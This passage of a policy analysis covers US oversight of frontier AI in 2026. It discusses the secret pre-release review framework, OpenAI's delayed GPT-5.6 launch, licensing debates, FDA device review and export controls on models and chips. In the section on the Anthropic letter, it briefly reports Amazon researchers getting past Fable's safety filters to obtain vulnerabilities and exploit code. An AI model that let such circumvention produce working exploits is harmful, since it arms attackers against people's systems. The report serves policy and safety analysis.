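The American order has the opposite problem because it sets a time limit but no standard that a model has to meet. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build, among other things, the classified cyber benchmark used to determine which models count as covered frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency in the lead role for evaluating commercial AI. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that a developer with a strong cyber model will probably have to approach the government to find out whether the model is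 covered.

The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who would get the models early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

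The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", not from the public release described in many summaries, and it doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public does. Suppose Company A plans to release a new model to its partners on March 1, 2027, and to the public two weeks later. If the government uses its full period, A must hand the model over by January 30, about six weeks before the public launch.

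The order's clause against mandatory licensing stops an agency from using the section on frontier models as authority to require a license. It doesn't prevent the agency from relying on other authority, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by statute. Another clause denies private parties any enforceable rights under the order, so a developer couldn't sue over a review that lasted 40 days.

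The order provides for access and for help in choosing partners, but it does not provide for a decision afterward or specify what happens if officials dislike what they find.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI waited for government clearance even before the framework existed. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to switch off two models, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 series but opened it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, that the government had asked for a limited start, and that officials knew who the partners were. The Next Web (2026) put the group at roughly 20 and described the release as the first American frontier launch under a government-managed access list.

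OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. The company complied, but according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it didn't believe that such a process "should become the long-term default".

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available the next day. The delay lasted 13 days, which is short for almost any licensing system. However, no published rule set out what OpenAI had to show to end the delay, or whom it could have asked to overrule the request.

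### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework had been finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day, more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed the framework at the White House. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to show it to anyone else.

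Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people close to those discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told the article's author that neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks" had a clear definition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have limited access to it.

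That last condition might hurt Company A more than the delay. Frontier developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so restricting a model for a month could slow work on the next one. But the condition would also address a risk that a rule about public release doesn't cover, which is that an unreleased model does damage from inside the company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Nobody outside the process knows how strict the restriction is.

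Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported the same day that the exemption might change. For now, Company B seems to have nothing to submit if it publishes its model's weights.

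It is unclear who decides. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that the White House had put no single department or official in charge, and that the national cyber director and the secretaries of the treasury and commerce led the work together. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence.

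Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government released 132 pages that month, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records covered by the narrowed request. Its index of those records, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), is still the best official evidence of what exists.

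One record is a seven-page document from July 31 titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it on grounds that included the exemption for classified information. But the official who confirmed the framework in August had defended keeping it private even though it was unclassified. An agency can classify a document later, but the government hasn't publicly explained why it changed its position. When the plaintiffs asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May that included a discussion with its lawyers, and withheld that too.

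The index also suggests that officials have kept using the process. It lists 28 records, nearly all emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated June 25 and the last September 17, almost seven weeks after the date on the framework. The index doesn't name the models. GPT-5.6 had been on general release since July, so the September messages probably concerned a different model, though it could have been an older restricted one for which the government was clearing more partners.

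The government justified withholding these emails by saying that the partners were drawn from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Developers apparently nominate their own customers and officials approve them, which would leave a hospital or small security firm that isn't already a customer with no obvious way to become a partner.

By early November the framework was still secret, and the government had not announced which models had gone through it.

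### Voluntary cooperation or de facto licensing

The administration defends this as cooperation on cybersecurity, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the whole order that way. On this view, a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and whoever has it first gets an advantage. If banks and power companies can use it a few weeks before everyone else, they can repair the worst flaws before criminals find them. The order specifically mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which can't afford much security of their own.

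On this view, developers take part because they also don't want their products to cause a disaster. The order sets no penalty for staying out and expressly does not require a license. The action against Anthropic rested on export law, which long predates the order. OpenAI agreed to a request and had its model cleared in 12 days. There is also a respectable argument for some secrecy, since a published benchmark could show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most.

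Critics look at what the government did rather than at the text. In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But he argues that together the steps gave the president the powers of a licensing authority: control over the standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. Congress never granted that control. The government had cut off Anthropic's models two weeks before OpenAI received its own request, and Conner considers the cutoff an implicit threat to every later release.

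The order of events before the Anthropic directive supports him. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause its release.

Conner's second argument is that secret rules could hide abuse. Officials could, he writes, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor that the president's family had invested in. He has no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders could not tell if it had. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) makes a similar argument about judicial review: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

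Free-market advocates have criticized the arrangement, as has the left. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than formal licensing because a company can't trace or dispute the decisions. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that it looked more arbitrary and burdensome than what the Biden administration had done.

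The administration could reply that it has statutes to rely on. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) surveyed laws that might support federal oversight and listed the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising. But each has its own conditions, and a company can't check whether those conditions are met until the government names the law it is relying on.

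Both sides agree that the order is voluntary on paper, so what matters is what happens to a company that refuses. The public record contains only two cases. Anthropic went ahead against officials' wishes and lost the ability to offer its models, while OpenAI complied and launched within two weeks. Two cases don't establish a policy, and the government had security reasons in both. But if Company A's board asked its lawyers whether it could safely decline, they would have to tell it about Anthropic. For a large developer of closed models, the critics' description seems more accurate.

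Conner still accepts that the government's action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Bills now before Congress would create versions of this power. In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), he also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that has promised the EU's AI Office a detailed report by launch day would need to know the answer.

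### The wider case for and against licensing

The strongest reason to require permission is that some harm can't be undone. A developer can't recall published weights. Even if it offers the model only through an API, an attack that starts an hour after launch may be over before anyone switches the model off. Fines and lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a company with $200 million in revenue released a model that helped cause $5 billion in damage, it would go bankrupt and most victims would get nothing. Requiring permission would also protect cautious companies, because a developer that wanted another month of testing wouldn't lose customers to one that skipped it.

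OpenAI used to support licensing. In May 2023, Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites the 2023 testimony as an example of the industry's "fickle policy promises". A less cynical explanation for the change is that the competition, especially from China, had become much closer.

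The companies now disagree among themselves. According to Gao, Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, OpenAI wants Congress to set uniform national standards, and Google prefers an industry-backed body that would verify voluntary audits. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the group wants Congress to make pre-release access compulsory (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

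Opponents doubt that licensing would make AI much safer. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that mandatory vetting would probably do little for security while harming innovation and competition. A licensing requirement wouldn't bind a foreign developer that posts its weights online. Testing before launch can also miss abilities that users discover later by giving the model better tools or instructions, and an official approval might then make customers less careful. Delay carries its own safety risk whenever defenders need the model as much as attackers do.

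Another worry is that the conditions for release will expand. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, imagines a government that first asks for proof that a model won't help build a cyberweapon, and later asks why the model disagrees with federal policy. This is plausible, since political content is among the main things China's test questions check.

In the United States, the First Amendment would provide some protection against such a requirement. Courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to publish, and tend to accept them only with narrow standards, short deadlines and quick judicial review. Courts haven't settled how far this protection covers model weights, but a licensing statute without those features would be much more likely to be struck down.

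Licensing can also favor companies that are already large. A startup may run out of money waiting for a 30-day review that a developer with a Washington office can handle. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy makes this worse, because the big companies have read the rules and most of their competitors haven't. Smaller labs told Nolan that even their exemption could hurt them if customers came to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed.

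*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. An authority could then examine how a developer manages risk without having to approve each launch. That avoids most of the delay, but it gives the public less protection against one bad release by a usually careful company.

If irreversibility is the main reason for licensing, a license is easiest to justify for publishing the weights of a very capable model, and hardest to justify for an API that the developer can shut down. The American framework reportedly does the reverse, applying to models behind an API and leaving out those with open weights. There are practical reasons for this. American officials can't review Chinese open models, and restricting only American ones might push users toward the Chinese ones.

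### Medical-device software

Software companies can generally launch products without government permission, but the main exception is software that diagnoses or treats patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed medical devices before sale since 1976.

Whether the FDA reviews a program depends on its intended use. A company can sell a program that recognizes objects in photographs without clearance, but it needs clearance to sell the same program for finding tumors in X-rays. In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device to exclude hospital billing software, general fitness apps and some tools that support doctors' decisions. Developers can usually tell whether their software needs review, and can ask the FDA if they can't.

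The standard depends on the device's risk. Most low-risk devices need no review. For a moderate-risk device, the company normally has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device can use a separate route called De Novo. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective and usually involves clinical trials.

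IDx-DR, a program that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, is an example of AI that needed government permission before release. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics and compared its results with those of expert graders. The program correctly identified 87 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and 90 percent of those who didn't. The FDA authorized it in April 2018, about three months after the company applied.

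The FDA aims to decide within 90 to 180 days, depending on the route, but the time a company spends answering questions doesn't count, so many reviews take longer. If the agency refuses, it has to explain its scientific reasoning. The company can ask a more senior official to review the decision and can eventually go to court. The FDA also publishes summaries of the devices it clears, which show competitors what sort of evidence was enough.

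| | China's filing | US framework, as reported | FDA device review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Releasing a covered closed model | Selling software for a medical use |
| Standard | Published tests, mostly of content | Classified benchmark for coverage; no known test for clearance | Equivalence, or safety and effectiveness |
| Authority | CAC | NSA for coverage; several offices for the review | FDA |
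| Deadline | None published | Up to 30 days of access; none known for a decision | 90 to 180 days, with pauses |
| Reasons | No clear right to them | None required | Written |
| Appeal | No clear route | None known | Within the FDA, then a court |

Updates were a serious difficulty because a significant change to a device normally requires a new application, and software companies change their products constantly. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer include a plan of future changes in its application for a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can retrain its program within the agreed limits without applying again. A frontier developer that updates a model every few weeks would need a similar arrangement.

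The FDA's evidence would be much harder to copy. The IDx-DR trial was possible because the program answers one question and experts can establish the right answer. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and nobody can run a trial on everything its users might ask. Comparison with an earlier product doesn't help much either, since developers build new frontier models to do things the old ones couldn't. Even for medical devices, a committee of the Institute of Medicine found in 2011 that clearance by comparison generally doesn't establish safety and effectiveness.

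The procedural features would transfer more easily. The White House could publish its seven pages without the classified benchmark, name one official to make the decision, and give a refused company written reasons, with the secret parts removed. None of this requires an agreed test of whether a model is safe. Congress would probably have to pass a law to give companies a deadline they could enforce or an appeal to a court.

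## Export controls on models and on remote access

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market using export law, not an AI statute. Congress wrote export law mainly for goods and technical secrets, and no court has decided whether it covers a person who types a question into a chatbot. The closest precedents involve encryption software in the 1990s and cloud computing after 2009, and they mostly favor the companies.

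### How US export control works

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls items that have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations. An item can be a physical product, a piece of software or "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. Before a company sends something abroad, it has to answer four questions:

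1. **Do the regulations cover the item?** They cover nearly everything in the United States or made there, but generally not information that anyone can already get.
2. **How does BIS classify it?** Sensitive items have a number on a control list, and the number determines which destinations require a license.
3. **Where is it going?**
4. **Who will use it, and for what?** A dangerous buyer or purpose can trigger a license requirement even for an item that isn't on the list.

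Most exports need no license. A company can ship an ordinary laptop to Germany without one, but it needs a license to ship the same laptop to a firm on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List.

An export can also happen inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip-making plans to a Chinese colleague in the next office, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. Their employer needs a license if it would need one to send the plans to China. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons for this purpose.

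BIS usually changes its requirements by publishing a rule, but it can impose a requirement on a single company immediately by sending an is-informed letter. In August 2022, such a letter stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, and BIS published a rule for the whole industry six weeks later. According to Just Security, these letters have typically concerned specific counterparties and often preceded public restrictions.

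### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered its web browser in two versions, one with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for ordinary computers to try them all. In 1995, a French student found one of these keys in eight days with about 120 workstations.

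Printed code was exempt from export controls. In 1995, MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a strong encryption program, as a book. Anyone could mail the book to Europe, but posting the same code on a website could be an illegal export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department, which then controlled encryption, told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995, and the case continued against the Commerce Department after President Clinton moved most encryption controls there the following year.

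In May 1999, a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a license to publish it restrained speech in advance. The majority found the scheme unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and didn't allow for judicial review. The ruling covered only source code, the text that people write and read. The dissenting judge thought even source code mainly serves to control a machine.

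The appeals court soon agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, Commerce relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion is not binding precedent, but another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

### Cloud software and the meaning of "release"

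Cloud computing raised a different question, because the customer uses a program without receiving it. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that renting out computing capacity is not in itself an export. In a 2011 opinion, it found that a cloud provider didn't need deemed export licenses for the foreign technicians who maintained its servers merely because customers stored controlled data there. BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014.

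The exemption applied only if the foreign customer could not download the software and received no license key, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinions also only interpret the regulations, so BIS can change its position more easily than if the exemption were written into them.

In 2016, BIS added a definition of "release" to the regulations. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on either in speech or writing. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained at the time that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology isn't one.

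### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

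Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, cutting off Fable did little to limit attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published its evidence.

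Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the first letter on June 12. As Mayer Brown sets out, he relied on two legal grounds:

- **Emerging technology.** Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
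- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries.

Lutnick warned that a violation would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic shut off access for every user because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so knowing a customer's location wasn't enough to comply. A user in Chicago might be a citizen, a permanent resident or a visiting foreign student, and the order would bar only the student.

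Lutnick's June 26 exemption covered a list of trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he could change the list "at any time". The exemption covered only Mythos, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This made sense because it had few users and the government knew who they were.

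Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became available again the next day. Alongside the settlement, and perhaps in return for it, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) promptly and to set aside staff and computing power for government testing.

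### The customer lawsuit

The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software with Fable and has employees in Canada. It sued in Washington on June 23, arguing, among other claims, that the directive exceeded Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by its law firm, Spencer Fane, and no judge ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

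Legion would have had a difficult case anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger must instead show that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers.

The government can also end a control before a court rules, then argue that the case is moot. It made this argument in a dispute over the export of computer files for 3-D-printed guns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). Courts sometimes continue with such a case if the government is likely to repeat its conduct, but a company that can export its product again has little reason to keep paying lawyers.

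### Is a model "technology"?

A model's weights are the easiest part to fit into export law because they resemble the technical secrets that BIS already controls. But Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers but not people who only use its products through the API.

Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a whole model as controlled technology, and that the letter didn't identify which other item the models help people develop, produce or use. The legal definition of technology depends on a connection to such an item.

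The government could probably supply one. BIS already controls some technology for developing "intrusion software" (programs that get past a computer's defenses), and a model that writes working exploits clearly helps develop it. But the same rules make exceptions for people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, as Anthropic's Mythos partners were doing.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exemption for published software, because Fable was widely available. This seems doubtful because the public could use Fable but couldn't obtain a copy. The exemption fits open-weight models much better. If Company B posted its weights for anyone to download, export law would generally stop applying to them.

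The emerging-technology ground also has a procedural problem. The statute directs officials from several departments to identify such technologies through a process that includes public comment. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter whether he had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

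Commerce's best answer is that the statute lists informing a company that it needs a license as an example of an interim control. But the provision applies to technologies that officials have already identified through the required process. Unless Commerce can show that it followed that process for Anthropic's models, the emerging-technology ground looks weak.

### Is answering a prompt a "release"?

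Someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, so under the 2016 definition it is hard to say what technology the company has revealed. BIS's opinions on cloud computing support the same reading.

The government has two serious replies. The first is that a model's answers can contain information the customer didn't already have. Ordinary cloud software mostly returns customers' own information in a more useful form, as when an accounting program adds up invoices. If Fable gave a foreign engineer working instructions for a controlled device, Anthropic might well have released technology under the existing rules. The 2009 and 2014 opinions weren't written with that possibility in mind.

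Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible for specific dangerous answers, but it doesn't obviously justify a ban on every answer, including recipes and travel advice. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous requests from the rest, and that argument depends on how serious Amazon's discovery was.

The government's other reply is that a rival could train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation, without stealing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying its models this way. Tech Policy Press mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

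Distillation is quite persuasive as a policy argument, since controlling weights achieves little if a foreign laboratory can approximate them through an API. The Harvard Law Review essay identifies a problem with it as a reading of the present regulations. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring a chatbot's answers under it.

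Distillation also takes many queries, so limiting heavy users and checking suspicious accounts would address it more directly than denying access to ordinary users abroad.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS didn't already have this power. That reading is reasonable, but courts usually give little weight to a later bill when they interpret an older law, and Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

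### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

The military-intelligence rule covers particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a license for every foreign person, including citizens of close allies and Anthropic's foreign staff.

Commerce's best defense of the worldwide requirement is the risk of diversion, which the rule expressly covers. A Russian officer could use a Canadian's account, or pay somebody in Singapore to pass on the answers. This is harder to detect than the diversion of physical goods, which customs officers can inspect, because a few lines of copied text leave almost no trace. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

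The diversion argument also applies to Americans, who could sell answers to the Russian officer as easily as a Canadian could, so nationality is a poor test of who will do it. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later, even though they probably had deeper access to the models than any customer. The original order seems to have been broader than the risk required.

### Free speech

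The June letter had much the same defects that the *Bernstein* majority found in the encryption rules. Lutnick published no standard for lifting the control and set himself no deadline, and Anthropic had no obvious way to get a prompt decision from a judge.

Access to a model is less clearly speech. Bernstein won because people read source code. Nobody reads weights, so a court could easily treat them as part of a machine. A model's answers have a stronger claim to count as speech, because they are ordinary text that users want to read. People outside the United States generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but foreign residents inside the country can, and Americans also have a right to receive information. The government would reply that it restricted a dangerous capability without regard to anyone's opinions, and courts allow such restrictions more readily.

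Legion also objected, citing a law that stops the president from using emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. That limit applies to sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exemption, so the argument would matter mainly if the government switched to sanctions law.

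Commerce therefore had a fairly strong claim to control the weights, a plausible claim to control certain dangerous answers, and a weak claim to control all access by foreigners. A company that receives such a letter still has to comply, even if it plans to contest the letter, because a willful violation is a crime.

### The abandoned rule on model weights

The Biden administration had tried a more conventional approach with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule added a new entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a license to send those weights almost anywhere, with an exception for certain companies based in the United States and allied countries. The rule did not cover published weights.

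Company A would have needed a license or an exception to copy its weights to a server in Singapore, but not to answer questions from customers there. Company B's model would have been below the threshold.

BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025 but took another 18 months to remove it formally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the entry for weights was removed on November 19, 2026. The regulations therefore still contained a control designed for AI models when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, although his department had promised not to use it.

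That entry no longer applies to A, but BIS could still send A an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests a fairer alternative using 0Y521, a temporary category on BIS's control list for items it hasn't yet classified. If officials published the technical features that worry them in that category, every developer could check its own model against the same description. However, a precise description would carry the same security risk as publishing the classified cyber benchmark.

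### Access to computing power

Export controls on chips have a similar gap. A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced Nvidia chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia over the internet, and under the 2009 opinion the rental itself isn't an export.

The Biden administration first sought to identify foreign cloud customers through a rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's purchase could allow the customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce could then have restricted particular customers or countries. Because the proposal relied on emergency economic powers, it didn't require treating a cloud rental as an export. The administration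 left office without finishing the rule.

Commerce has since made customer checks a condition of licenses to export certain chips to China. Under a January 15 rule in the Federal Register (2026), the applicant must show that the buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access, and must list remote users connected with China, Russia and six other places. These conditions apply only to buyers of those chips, so they don't bind a cloud company that has none.

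The Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending at the end of June 2026, would cover rented chips as well as models. BIS published its own rule without waiting for the Act to pass, and that rule took effect on November 19.

The November rule regulates the physical chips, based on what the exporter knows about their future use, without deciding whether remote access is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement can also arise later. If a data center in Thailand already has the chips and then takes on a large Chinese customer, its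 operator needs a license for the change of use.

This approach is much safer legally than the theory in the Anthropic letter, because nobody doubts that BIS can control where chips go and what they are used for. It also leaves most of the 2009 opinion intact. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption considerably but does not abolish it. A Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center seems to remain outside the rule, because the chips never leave the United States.

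The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would perform roughly 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, they would need more than six years for a training run the size of Company B's, but could repeat the main training run behind DeepSeek-R1 in about four months.

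The limit is therefore strict enough to stop a Chinese laboratory from training a frontier model in one rented data center. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. A laboratory might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, but splitting a training run among them would be slow. It could more easily use the rented computers to run finished models or generate training data.

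Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Online stores and social media companies can keep using rented chips for commercial recommendation systems. BIS also now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers likely routes for diversion. It exempts companies based in the United States if the exporter files reports. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centers to be among the most disputed points.

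| Activity | Position before June 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a model's weights publicly | Generally outside the rules | Same |
| Sending closed weights abroad | On the control list above 10^26 operations, but not enforced | Off the list; BIS can still send a letter |
| Letting a foreign person use a model through an API | Not an export, according to BIS's opinions | Unclear; the one order that treated it as a release is gone |
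| Sending advanced chips to a Chinese company's data center abroad | License required | Same |
| Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Not an export in itself | The data center needs a license above the threshold |

### What a developer can do

Suppose that in 2027 Commerce sends Company A a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Company A already has reason to prepare for this. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's pre-release process. Company A would have four options short of switching the model off.

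A could check nationality, which is the only option that matches the wording of the June directive but also the hardest to carry out. It would need to see a passport or residence document from every user, and many users would refuse. For business customers, it would also need to check every employee who uses a shared account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that requests can reach a model indirectly, through coding tools, automated agents or software that automatically switches to the newest model. A hospital, for example, may not know which model answered a question or which nurse asked it. A could ask business customers to certify their own users, but it would then depend on their records.

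Regional blocking is much cheaper. Developers can refuse requests from particular countries by checking internet addresses and payment details, and the leading American developers already refuse service in China. Users can get around this with a VPN, which disguises their location. Blocking would be a sensible response to a license requirement for named countries, but it would not have satisfied the June directive, which also covered, for example, a French citizen in Boston.

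With staged access, A would first give access to a short list of organizations it knows well, then add others as the government became more comfortable. Access to Mythos resumed this way. The approach suits a specialized security model, and A could draw up the list before it received any letter. If the model had millions of ordinary users, A would still lose nearly all of them for a while.

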